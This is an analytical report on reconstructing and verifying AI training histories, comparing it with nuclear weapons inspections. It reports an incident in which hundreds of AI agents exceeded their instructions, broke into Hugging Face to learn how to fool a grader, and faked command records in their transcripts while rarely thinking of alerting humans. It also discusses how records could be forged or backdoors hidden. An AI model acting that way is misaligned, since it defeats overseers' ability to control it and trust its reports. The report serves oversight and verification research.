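The extra visits corrected at least one basic mistake. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent who was one of the main organisers.

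The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 150,000 entries from the message board. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

The investigators then tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. OpenAI staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so an investigation that relied only on that search would have missed most of what happened.

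For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, 93 successes are compatible with a true figure from about 86% to 97%.

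The same test would suit a training history. An investigator could pick random hours from a utility's meter readings and look for the jobs that used the power, or pick random jobs from the scheduler log and look for their checkpoints. The test works best when the developer does not control the list the investigator samples from. In the OpenAI case, the company supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

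The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and compute available. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time and used them to estimate when the actions in between took place. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and tried to predict them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The real errors are probably larger, because the known times tended to cluster together and the test could not measure errors in long stretches without a known time.

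Hugging Face provided an outside check by reporting that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, when the transcripts also show the agents losing access. The two August reports agree on when some of the main events happened, but this is weaker evidence because both relied on OpenAI's data. The start is harder to date. OpenAI's narrative begins with an agent accidentally leaving a file on the shared system on 8 May, but the table at the end of the same report lists a file from 20 April.

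At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of commands. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked out how to make the record differ from what they did. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They had missed these in an earlier search for deception, and they overlooked at least one known case in their later search. They could not rule out subtler falsification.

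Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though it made up only about 5% of the agents. It made mistakes, once overlooking a large amount of data, and tended to accept the attackers' view of their own behaviour. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A future investigation could at least have a different company's model check a sample of the results.

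About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents often understood that they were exceeding their instructions, and that hardly any considered alerting a human. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had originally reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how to fool the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures come from the AI analysis, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully.

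The investigators could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also could not rule out that a few agents ran on other models, or that some agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

The investigation did not cover the questions closest to a training history. OpenAI says its research model trained while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access, which might help explain its behaviour. But the investigators had not agreed to study how the behaviour arose. They also did not look into whether the model had produced training data for OpenAI's commercial models. Tracing that would have required data manifests and checkpoints rather than transcripts.

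This investigation was thorough for a voluntary arrangement, and the investigators' repeated requests for data clearly improved it. But OpenAI still decided what they could look at. The investigators also needed six days on site and a great deal of computing to reconstruct roughly one week that had ended less than three weeks before they arrived, whereas a developer's training history covers years.

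### Deletion and fabrication

Records often disappear without anyone intending to hide anything. The surviving paper rolls in the JEEP II archive sat on shelves, marked for disposal after five years. Some of OpenAI's transcripts had gaps because a container (the enclosed computing environment an agent works in) had reset and wiped the most recent activity. The investigators estimated that these resets erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

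A retention duty would require developers to keep certain records for a fixed period, which need not cost much. A developer that saved a full 4-terabyte checkpoint every week of a 13-week run would have 52 terabytes to store. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost roughly $1,000 a month, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training such a model. Logs and code take up far less space. The duty would matter most for failed and abandoned runs, because companies otherwise have little reason to keep those records.

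When a company expects a lawsuit or an investigation, its lawyers can impose a legal hold, which tells staff to stop routine deletion of anything relevant. The hold works only if the company also suspends automatic deletion, because telling staff to preserve email will not stop a script that deletes old checkpoints every Sunday.

Investigators should copy the most fragile records before they start asking detailed questions, because the questions reveal what they are interested in. Speed also matters when nobody is acting in bad faith, because a company that wipes compromised machines risks destroying evidence unless it copies them first. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised system when it took the system offline on 5 July, but later wiped and reinstalled some of the affected machines to remove the intruders. Its copy of the main message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents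 had gained enough control to edit the board fairly easily.

When investigators copy files, they can also make a cryptographic commitment to each one. Reistad and colleagues published the fingerprint of a JEEP II data file from 2010. The fingerprint would reveal any change made after they accessed the file in July 2021, but not changes made in the previous eleven years.

For paper records, forensic examiners can sometimes fill that gap. They can estimate the age of ink, or find the impressions that handwriting left on the pages underneath, which show the order in which the pages were written. Digital files lack this physical evidence, so investigators have to look for inconsistencies instead. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of its Llama run, with causes including faulty chips, network problems and software bugs. A log of a similar run with only a handful of interruptions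 would look suspicious, as would one in which the failures came at regular intervals. A careful forger could add realistic failures, but would also have to fake matching dips in the power readings and complaints in the engineers' messages.

Reistad and colleagues ask why anyone would fabricate records when they could claim to have lost them. For past AI training, that excuse will often be plausible, and sometimes true. Investigators can test it by asking whether the company lost similar records from the same months, who had permission to delete them, and whether the deletion happened before or after the company learned of the investigation. Backups may answer the last question. If one from May contains a folder of checkpoints and one from June does not, investigators know roughly when the folder disappeared and which access logs to read.

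## Checking a training record by recomputing parts of it

Records can agree with one another and still be false. If the developer has kept checkpoints, data and code, inspectors can test the records by repeating some of the training. They load one checkpoint, train the model on the data that supposedly came next, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

To rerun a segment, meaning the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints, inspectors need the weights, the optimiser state, the data in its exact order, the code, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They also need the random seed, a number from which the software derives all its supposedly random choices. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original (about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B), so inspectors would rerun only a random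 selection of segments.

### From stolen models to hidden training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed this method in *Proof-of-Learning* for two other purposes. It would let a company prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own, and it would let people who pay strangers to do part of their training check the work. The developer logs which data went into each batch and saves the weights at intervals, so a verifier can repeat any steps it chooses.

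The method relies on training being easier to run forwards than backwards. At each step, the software calculates:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to work backwards to invent plausible earlier checkpoints. Jia and colleagues calculated that this takes at least as much computation as training.

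Other researchers later found ways to fake a record that take less compute. Broadly, a forger could choose starting weights close to the finished ones, craft data that pushed the model toward the finished weights, or join the records of two separate runs. A developer hiding its training is also harder to catch than a thief, because it has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than it used to train the model.

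*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the method to checking compliance with rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The moments must be random because a developer who could predict them could swap in false weights just beforehand. When inspectors later examined the chip, the developer would have to produce a training record leading to weights that matched the fingerprint. The inspectors would then rerun segments of the recorded training on an isolated cluster that both sides trusted.

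Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer has 100,000 H100s, each of which takes a snapshot about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run that used twice the compute limit, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year if the limit were 10^25 FLOP. If the limit were 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, they would need to examine about 24,000 a year.

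Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to enforce the higher limit worldwide. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, about 230 inspectors would be enough. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The world probably already has more compute than Shavit assumed, and the number of checks grows in proportion to compute. The scheme also requires chips to take the snapshots, which today's chips do not do.

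*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed several tests for recognising a forged record, a problem Shavit had not solved, under the name proof-of-training-data.

The first measure limits the developer's choices before training starts. The developer has to derive the random seed from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, and the seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes all three. A dishonest developer therefore cannot craft a document to steer the model at a particular moment in training, because it does not know when the document will come up until the dataset is final.

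The second test uses a model's tendency to remember what it has just read. For any text, the inspector calculates:

memorisation = average error on texts kept out of training − error on this text

The score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, then fades. Checkpoints that a forger made by blending two real ones do not show this peak. Inspectors can run the test on 1% of the data without retraining anything. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training.

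Inspectors can also measure how much the weights changed between neighbouring checkpoints. An unusually large change may mean that the developer joined two runs, so inspectors can choose that segment to retrain.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 18 saved checkpoints. When they joined two runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before it. They also secretly added data to single segments, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% of computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions because an inspector cannot test for texts that the developer never disclosed. But the weights moved unusually far in those segments, and retraining the segments exposed the difference.

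These results are encouraging, but the models were small. The memorisation effect grew stronger with size among public models of up to a billion parameters, although it seemed weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The tests also do not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot fix the order of data that the model has not generated yet, and this gap is bigger now than it was in 2023.

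### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of segments are false and inspectors check n segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of segments are false and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

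The number of segments to check barely depends on how long the run was, but the compute needed to rerun them depends on how many segments the developer divided it into. If a run like Llama's had 1,000 segments, rerunning 300 would take about 9 million H100-hours, or 30% of the run, which is too much for a spot check. With 30,000 segments, rerunning 300 would take about 310,000 H100-hours, or 1% of the run. But at 4 terabytes for each full checkpoint, the developer would have to store 120,000 terabytes, which would cost about $2.4 million a month at the cloud price used earlier. A regulator would have to choose between requiring expensive storage and using far more compute on reruns.

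The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false segment when they rerun it. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of detection in the example falls from 95% to 78%.

A developer may need to falsify far less than 1% of a run. If it altered 10 segments out of 30,000, then 300 checks would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need nearly 9,000 checks for a 95% chance, which would mean repeating almost a third of the training. Ten segments could be enough to teach the model from a banned dataset or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Tülu's preference training improved the model's scores with far less compute than ten such segments. Choi and colleagues accept that their tests do not yet detect backdoors or copyright violations that involve small amounts of data.

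Random sampling is therefore better suited to questions about most of a run, such as its total compute or main data sources. For anything smaller, inspectors should also choose some segments deliberately, perhaps where the weights moved furthest or where an engineer remembers something odd. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a developer preparing a false record cannot be sure which tests it has to pass.

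### Why reruns differ

Even an honest rerun will usually give slightly different weights. Chips store numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1,000 and gets 1,000. If it adds another 4, it still has 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits large sums among many small processors that may finish in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first but grow as each training step builds on the last.

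Jia and colleagues, and later researchers who built on their work, accept a rerun if its result is close enough to the recorded checkpoint. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two by roughly how far the weights moved during the segment. If the tolerance is too small, inspectors will accuse honest developers, and if it is too large, they will miss small changes to the data. A mismatch could also come from a faulty chip. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how they would investigate mismatches, because a cheating developer could otherwise blame them all on malfunctions.

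Developers can avoid most of the problem by making the software perform every operation in a fixed order, so that a rerun on the same type of chip gives identical results. This slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly puts the overhead at about 5% for its own training.

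Deterministic settings may slow training more for the largest models. Developers often split each layer of such a model between several chips, which must constantly combine their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the existing deterministic settings cut the capacity of the connections between these chips by 64% to 89%. They propose writing special software to avoid the loss.

### Proving the training without showing it

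A developer may be reluctant to give inspectors its weights and data, especially if the inspectors work for a rival state. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training step followed the declared procedure without showing the inspector the model or the data.

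Existing systems are far too slow to prove a whole frontier training run. One took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that full proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Earlier systems also convert the model's arithmetic to a simplified form, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

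Checking samples of a record takes much less computation than checking all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the company commit to a record of the model's calculations, then reveal only the entries along randomly chosen paths. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, but only for inference.

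In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a sampling design for training. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. It builds them so that it can later show that one document belongs to the dataset without revealing the rest.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the declared procedure. This connects the published fingerprints to work on real chips.
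3. As training continues, the chips calculate fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Each step's fingerprints join a chain, so the developer cannot change an old one unnoticed.
4. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, make their own fingerprints of the data passing between servers. Without them, the developer could publish a consistent set of fingerprints for training that never happened.
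5. The auditor signs off the chain so far and only then reveals which step, result and entries it wants to check. The developer loads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the calculation on its own hardware, and produces a proof that the entries are correct and match both sets of fingerprints.

The developer can also promise at the start that the run will not exceed a set number of FLOP. Each proof then includes a running total, which would help enforce a compute threshold. A second run on undeclared chips would not appear in that total, so inspectors would still need to account for the developer's chip-hours.

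If at least 1% of the entries in a sampled result are wrong, an auditor who checks 4,605 of them has about a 10^−20 chance of missing every wrong entry, by the same formula as before. That probability applies only to the result the auditor chose. If the developer falsified one training step in a million, the auditor would probably never ask about that step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from deterministic software, and the fingerprints account for another 0.5% to 1.5%. Storage is cheap if the developer keeps the weights for only the latest 100 steps, which would take 81 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To let the auditor choose any step from a million-step run, the developer would have to keep 810,000 terabytes or recreate the missing weights from occasional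 checkpoints.

These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The researchers have figures for some components but have not measured the whole design on a frontier run. The 2% to 10% estimate excludes the overhead of splitting layers between chips. They also expect the proofs to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, around the middle of 2029. That seems optimistic, because they list 13 unsolved problems. One is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward calculation that training depends on, for a model with even a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

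The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models. It does not yet work for mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model depends on it. But several leading developers now use mixture-of-experts models, so the first working version might not apply to their models.

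### Network taps, sealed rooms and secure chips

Cankaya also relies on network taps but would check what they record by ordinary recomputation. The developer would take whatever data the inspectors asked for into an air-gapped room, which has no connection to outside networks. Computers there would repeat the work and release only the agreed answer. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

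An advantage of this approach is that inspectors could add it to existing data centres. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, preferably less than 1%. These are design requirements, not results. The approach needs people or cameras to watch the equipment, because Cankaya does not expect seals and other anti-tampering devices to be enough against a capable state.

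Secure hardware would put the checks next to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof case holds an AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can monitor everything going in and out. These second processors could work together across cases to certify, for instance, that training a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had trained a model above a threshold on a given group of chips. If somebody tried to open a case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements.

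| Approach | What inspectors must trust | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps with air-gapped recomputation (Cankaya) | Taps and computers they have made or checked, plus physical guards | Could use existing parts, but nobody has shown the full system working | Work that never crosses a tapped cable, unless another check finds it |
| Taps with zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The taps and the cryptography | Estimated 36 months to a proof of concept | Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models |
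| FlexHEG (Petrie and colleagues) | The case, the second processor and the factories that made them | Needs new hardware and solutions to several technical problems | Work on chips without it |

FlexHEG would probably give the most complete record, but it is the slowest to introduce. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Cankaya raises the more basic objection that rival states may never trust an advanced chip that the other side or its suppliers could have altered.

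Combining taps with recomputation looks like the best choice for an agreement in the next few years. It keeps the complicated computers separate from the simple devices that collect the evidence, and it lets inspectors start making fingerprints before anyone has decided how to check them.

### Whether to verify only inference first

In 2026 researchers also disagreed about whether inspectors should try to verify training at all in the near future. Under Plan A and similar proposals, governments could allow most monitored chips to run approved models but not to train new ones. Inspectors would then need to check only that the chips were doing inference.

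Inference is much easier to repeat than training, because the weights stay the same and a million tokens of input take up only a few megabytes. To repeat one training step on a 405-billion-parameter model, inspectors need about 4 terabytes of weights and optimiser state, which change with every step. Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves between racks of servers. At 10 megabytes a second, ordinary text would get through easily, but a one-terabyte update to a model's weights would take more than a day.

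According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, governments might be able to introduce measures to slow AI training in about a year. One proposal is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy new checkpoints before anyone could copy them out. Another is to recompute enough of the output to leave less than 0.01% of it available for hidden messages. Either measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers might need at least another year to work around it, unless AI greatly accelerated their research.

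However, memory wiping is not ready. In an initial test in 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and prove it had done so, and more than 100 terabytes remained unwiped. Removing the solid-state drives might cut the time to under an hour, but that is still too slow to repeat every few minutes. Researchers are also developing training methods that exchange much less data, but have little experience using them at frontier scale.

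A developer could also use permitted inference to help with forbidden training. It might generate rollouts on the monitored chips, use them to train a model on a small hidden cluster, and try to load the updated weights back onto the monitored chips. Companies would also have a commercial reason to argue for a definition of inference that included some learning, and the restriction would achieve less the more learning the definition allowed.

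Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues disagree, arguing that if inspectors cannot verify pre-training, they cannot verify anything that depends on it. An inference check could show that a data centre ran only an approved model, but that model might have come from an illegal training run or contain a backdoor. To deal with this, some supporters of starting with inference would test the finished models until training verification is ready.

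Starting with inference seems right for a government that wants to slow AI development quickly, because it doesn't require first solving several open problems in cryptography. But it would give almost no help to someone reconstructing a training history. If governments want that history later, they should at least require developers to keep checkpoints and lodge commitments for any training they still allow.

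### Runs that came before the commitments

If the developer made no commitments at the time of a run, inspectors can recompute only from records the developer supplies. A successful rerun shows that the supplied data turns one supplied checkpoint into the next. It does not show when the training happened, or that the developer did no other training.

A dishonest developer could even carry out a real training run on acceptable data years later and present its checkpoints as the original history, and every segment would pass. But the false run would end with different weights from the model the developer released, so inspectors should begin with a copy of the finished model that somebody else holds. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, so any history it offered for that model would have to lead to those weights. For a closed model, a cloud company that hosted it may have a dated copy.

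Even if the record has the right end point, the developer has more freedom than it would in a new run. It may have chosen its own random seed, in which case inspectors cannot use Choi and colleagues' proposal to derive the starting weights and data order from the dataset. They can still use the memorisation test if the checkpoints and data have survived.

Many old runs will have only a few checkpoints left. If ten evenly spaced ones remained from a run like Llama's, rerunning a single segment would take about 3 million H100-hours. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the inspectors' share of this computation. The developer reruns the segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints much closer together, and the inspectors recompute some of the short segments between them. If the new run ends close to the old checkpoint, it supports the developer's account, although the developer still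 has to rerun the whole segment.

The rerun may also fail for innocent reasons. The developer might have replaced its A100s with newer chips that round differently, or lost the exact version of a program it used in 2023. Inspectors could allow a wider tolerance for old runs, but this would make small changes easier to hide.

Shavit recommends that companies begin publishing fingerprints of the records of their large training runs now, before any law requires it. The fingerprints would stop a company from rewriting its records later, and inspectors would know which version to test. They would not prove that the company had declared every run.

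## Whether inspections should search for hidden activity or assess what happened

Inspectors can use records, interviews and recomputation for two purposes. In a search, they test a specific suspicion by looking in a particular place or set of files, for example to check a claim that a developer trained an undeclared model in a rented warehouse. In an assessment, they judge whether the developer's whole account of its activities is coherent, correct and complete. Inspections often mix the two, but the main aim affects who is sent, where they go, how long they need and what it means if they find nothing.

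Searchers go to the sites they suspect, ideally without warning. They have to recognise evidence quickly, and they often rely on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Assessors go wherever they can check part of the developer's account, which may mean spending weeks at a data centre that nobody suspects. A search can be over in a day, whereas an assessment of a large programme can take years. Assessors need people who can reconcile chip-hours, invoices and code, and probably AI models to help read the records. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, complained in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to AI chips and services can do the research that would hold developers accountable.

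A search that finds nothing makes the suspicion less likely but rarely disposes of it. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a tip is true, and that a search would have a 60% chance of finding evidence if it were. If they find nothing, the chance that the tip is true falls to:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

The inspectors have also learned nothing about other buildings, and perhaps not much about the one they searched. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) describes how American specialists visited a large underground complex in North Korea in 1999 and 2000 because their government suspected that it hid a nuclear reactor. They concluded that it was not a reactor, but didn't establish what it was.

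If an assessment finds no problem, inspectors can report that the developer's account adds up to within a certain margin, which is more useful than reporting that a search found nothing. They can still be wrong if the developer controls most of their sources, or if the account leaves out a whole programme.

### South Africa's dismantled weapons

Robert Kelley is an American nuclear weapons engineer who inspected South Africa, Iraq and Libya for the IAEA. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published his account, which is especially valuable because the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa and shredded some of them after they turned up. But Kelley helped lead the work he is judging, so his praise for it deserves some caution.

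South Africa secretly built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991. That year it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, the material in its bombs, without having to say what it was for. In 1993 it announced that it had built the weapons and invited the IAEA to check that they were gone. The government offered access to every site connected with the programme, and to others case by case. It ruled out questions about foreign suppliers and about the military systems for delivering the weapons. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did not stop the inspectors from reaching a conclusion.

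The inspectors could not examine the weapons, and South Africa had destroyed most of the records. But the uranium was still there, so they spent hundreds of person-days comparing how much the enrichment plants had produced with what had become of it. The work on the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, and Kelley was the only weapons engineer. Inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium and contaminated one with the other. They knew enough about the programme to explain the find, which inspectors searching for hidden activity might have taken as proof of a secret test.

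The inspectors understood the main facts within six months, and by 1995 the IAEA had verified that South Africa's 1991 declaration of its nuclear material was correct. But the IAEA took until 2010 to reach its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. The delay was partly legal, because South Africa did not accept the wider inspections needed for that conclusion until 2002. Measuring old waste was also slow, and some of the measurements took until 2012.

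Kelley reports that everything South Africa declared about the weapons proved true "as far as could be determined". That seems to be as much as an assessment can establish when most of the paperwork is gone. The inspectors in South Africa had a cooperative government and tonnes of material to measure. Inspectors would have much less evidence from an AI developer that had deleted its checkpoints, although they could still count its chips and ask its electricity supplier for old meter readings.

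### Iraq, where inspectors could go anywhere

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept inspections at any place and time, with access to any person or document. A new commission, UNSCOM, dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and an IAEA Action Team with nuclear work. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. UNSCOM initially thought the inspections might take 90 days, but they continued, with a four-year break, until 2003. Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting the large UN support staff.

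The most famous search took place in September 1991. Before dawn, inspectors raided an office building that American intelligence had identified. They gathered thousands of pages, but Iraqi officials refused to let them keep the documents. The next day the inspectors raided another building and refused to hand over the documents they found there. Iraq kept the team in a car park for several days before letting it leave with the documents. Inspectors had already smuggled out two progress reports that explicitly described Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and these guided the Action Team's work for years.

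This is about as decisive as a search can be. Its success depended on knowing which buildings to raid and on having people who could read Arabic well enough to pick out the important pages quickly. About 90% of the team were American, which helped it use American intelligence but probably made it look less impartial.

Even with these powers, inspectors did not find everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former military head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan after a family quarrel. In response, Iraq blamed him for its earlier obstruction and handed over a large batch of documents it had been withholding. It also admitted to a crash effort in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel, and to filling weapons with biological agents. Four years of highly intrusive inspections had not forced these admissions.

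The inspectors' orders to destroy or disable anything Iraq could use for nuclear weapons also made it harder to work out what had happened. The inspectors feared that Iraq might throw them out before they finished, so they destroyed centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) and blew up buildings without fully examining them. As a result, they lost the evidence of how Iraqi centrifuge designs had developed. When they later asked about one building, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up. A regulator could make the same mistake by ordering a developer to delete an illegal model before anyone had studied its weights.

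Besides searching for weapons, UNSCOM painstakingly compared the weapons and components Iraq had imported or made with those it had used or destroyed, according to The Conversation. Inspectors could infer from the difference what might still be hidden. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of it, so a gap could mean either a hidden stockpile or undocumented destruction. UNSCOM could never guarantee that Iraq had nothing left, partly because even a handful of missiles filled with nerve agent would have been dangerous.

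Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, when the United States was claiming that the country had restarted its nuclear programme. The main US evidence included an order for aluminium tubes, allegedly for centrifuges. The Action Team visited the trading company that had issued the order and read the tenders. The specifications exactly matched the casing of an Italian rocket and were unsuitable for centrifuges. Inspectors then went through the records of one trading house after another. Magnets that had also aroused suspicion turned out to be for loudspeakers.

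A French-led group of forensic specialists copied the companies' hard drives in full and analysed them elsewhere, so that company staff could not watch the search and learn what they were looking for. They made two copies of each drive and left one with the Iraqis under seal, so that either side could show if the other had altered the data. They found no nuclear transactions. The approaching invasion ended the work in early March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion, confirmed nearly all of the Action Team's findings about the absence of a nuclear programme.

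Kelley describes the Iraqis as highly cooperative by this time, but The Conversation reports that Iraq kept impeding inspections and rejected long-term monitoring. The accounts may differ because Kelley worked on nuclear weapons, while disputes over chemical and biological weapons were harder to settle. Either way, the inspectors were right about the nuclear programme, and the governments that invaded did not accept their conclusion.

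### Libya and Iran

Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear programme. Two weapons engineers, including Kelley, spent about 30 person-days there and visited about 20 facilities. They found equipment that could have contributed to a bomb, but no effort to build one. They noticed that everything Libya had declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli, but no government had briefed them on the programme and they had no information about where else to look. Libya also withheld financial and government papers, apparently to hide corruption rather than weapons. AI developers might also withhold records to hide something embarrassing that is unrelated to training.

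The IAEA's 2015 assessment of Iran is closer to what an AI inspectorate might have to do, since it concerned work that had mostly ended years before and that Iran denied doing. In July 2015, as part of the diplomacy around the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for settling questions about possible weapons research. Iran had until mid-October to answer them, and the IAEA would report by mid-December.

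The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible sign of the work after 2009. The IAEA reached this firm conclusion even though Iran still disputed the events. But it reported that Iran's extensive alterations to Parchin, a military site where it suspected explosives tests, had seriously undermined its ability to verify what happened there. The IAEA's governing board closed the matter two weeks after receiving the report.

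In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at several places Iran had not declared, and in 2025 the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them, as part of a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's 2015 assessment was therefore right about the broad history but missed important parts of it. A tight deadline and a diplomatic deal that depended on the result probably discouraged the agency from investigating further.

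### The case for searching

The main argument for searches is that a single discovery can prove what years of accounting would only suggest. The Iraqi progress reports did this, and a checkpoint from an undeclared training run might too. The possibility of a search should also deter cheating, because any forgotten backup or former employee could expose it.

Deterrence is hard to measure, and a power that inspectors never use may lose its effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but Baker and colleagues note that none has ever taken place. That could mean the threat of inspection deters violations, or that governments find such requests too confrontational to make.

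Searches also depend on good tips. If a hidden run could have taken place in any of 500 data centres and inspectors had time to visit ten, choosing at random would give them a 2% chance of visiting the right one. Tips can also be out of date. Kelley says that much of what governments gave the Action Team in 2002 consisted of suspicions about ten years old, which inspectors had long since resolved.

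Inspectors can find some leads themselves by looking for gaps in a developer's accounts or talking to its staff, which makes a search less dependent on intelligence agencies. These methods do not help much if the people involved in the hidden activity are few, loyal and well paid.

A more serious objection is that a search cannot prove the absence of hidden activity, so sceptics can always ask for another one. In Iraq, informants claimed that highly enriched uranium was buried in unspecified graveyards and that weapons factories lay under Saddam Hussein's palaces. Inspectors checked the palaces in 1998 and found no factories. Digging up graveyards would have caused an uproar, and the claim was implausible because Iraq had never learned to make such uranium. According to Kelley, the United States still kept pressing the Action Team to say publicly that issues remained unsettled.

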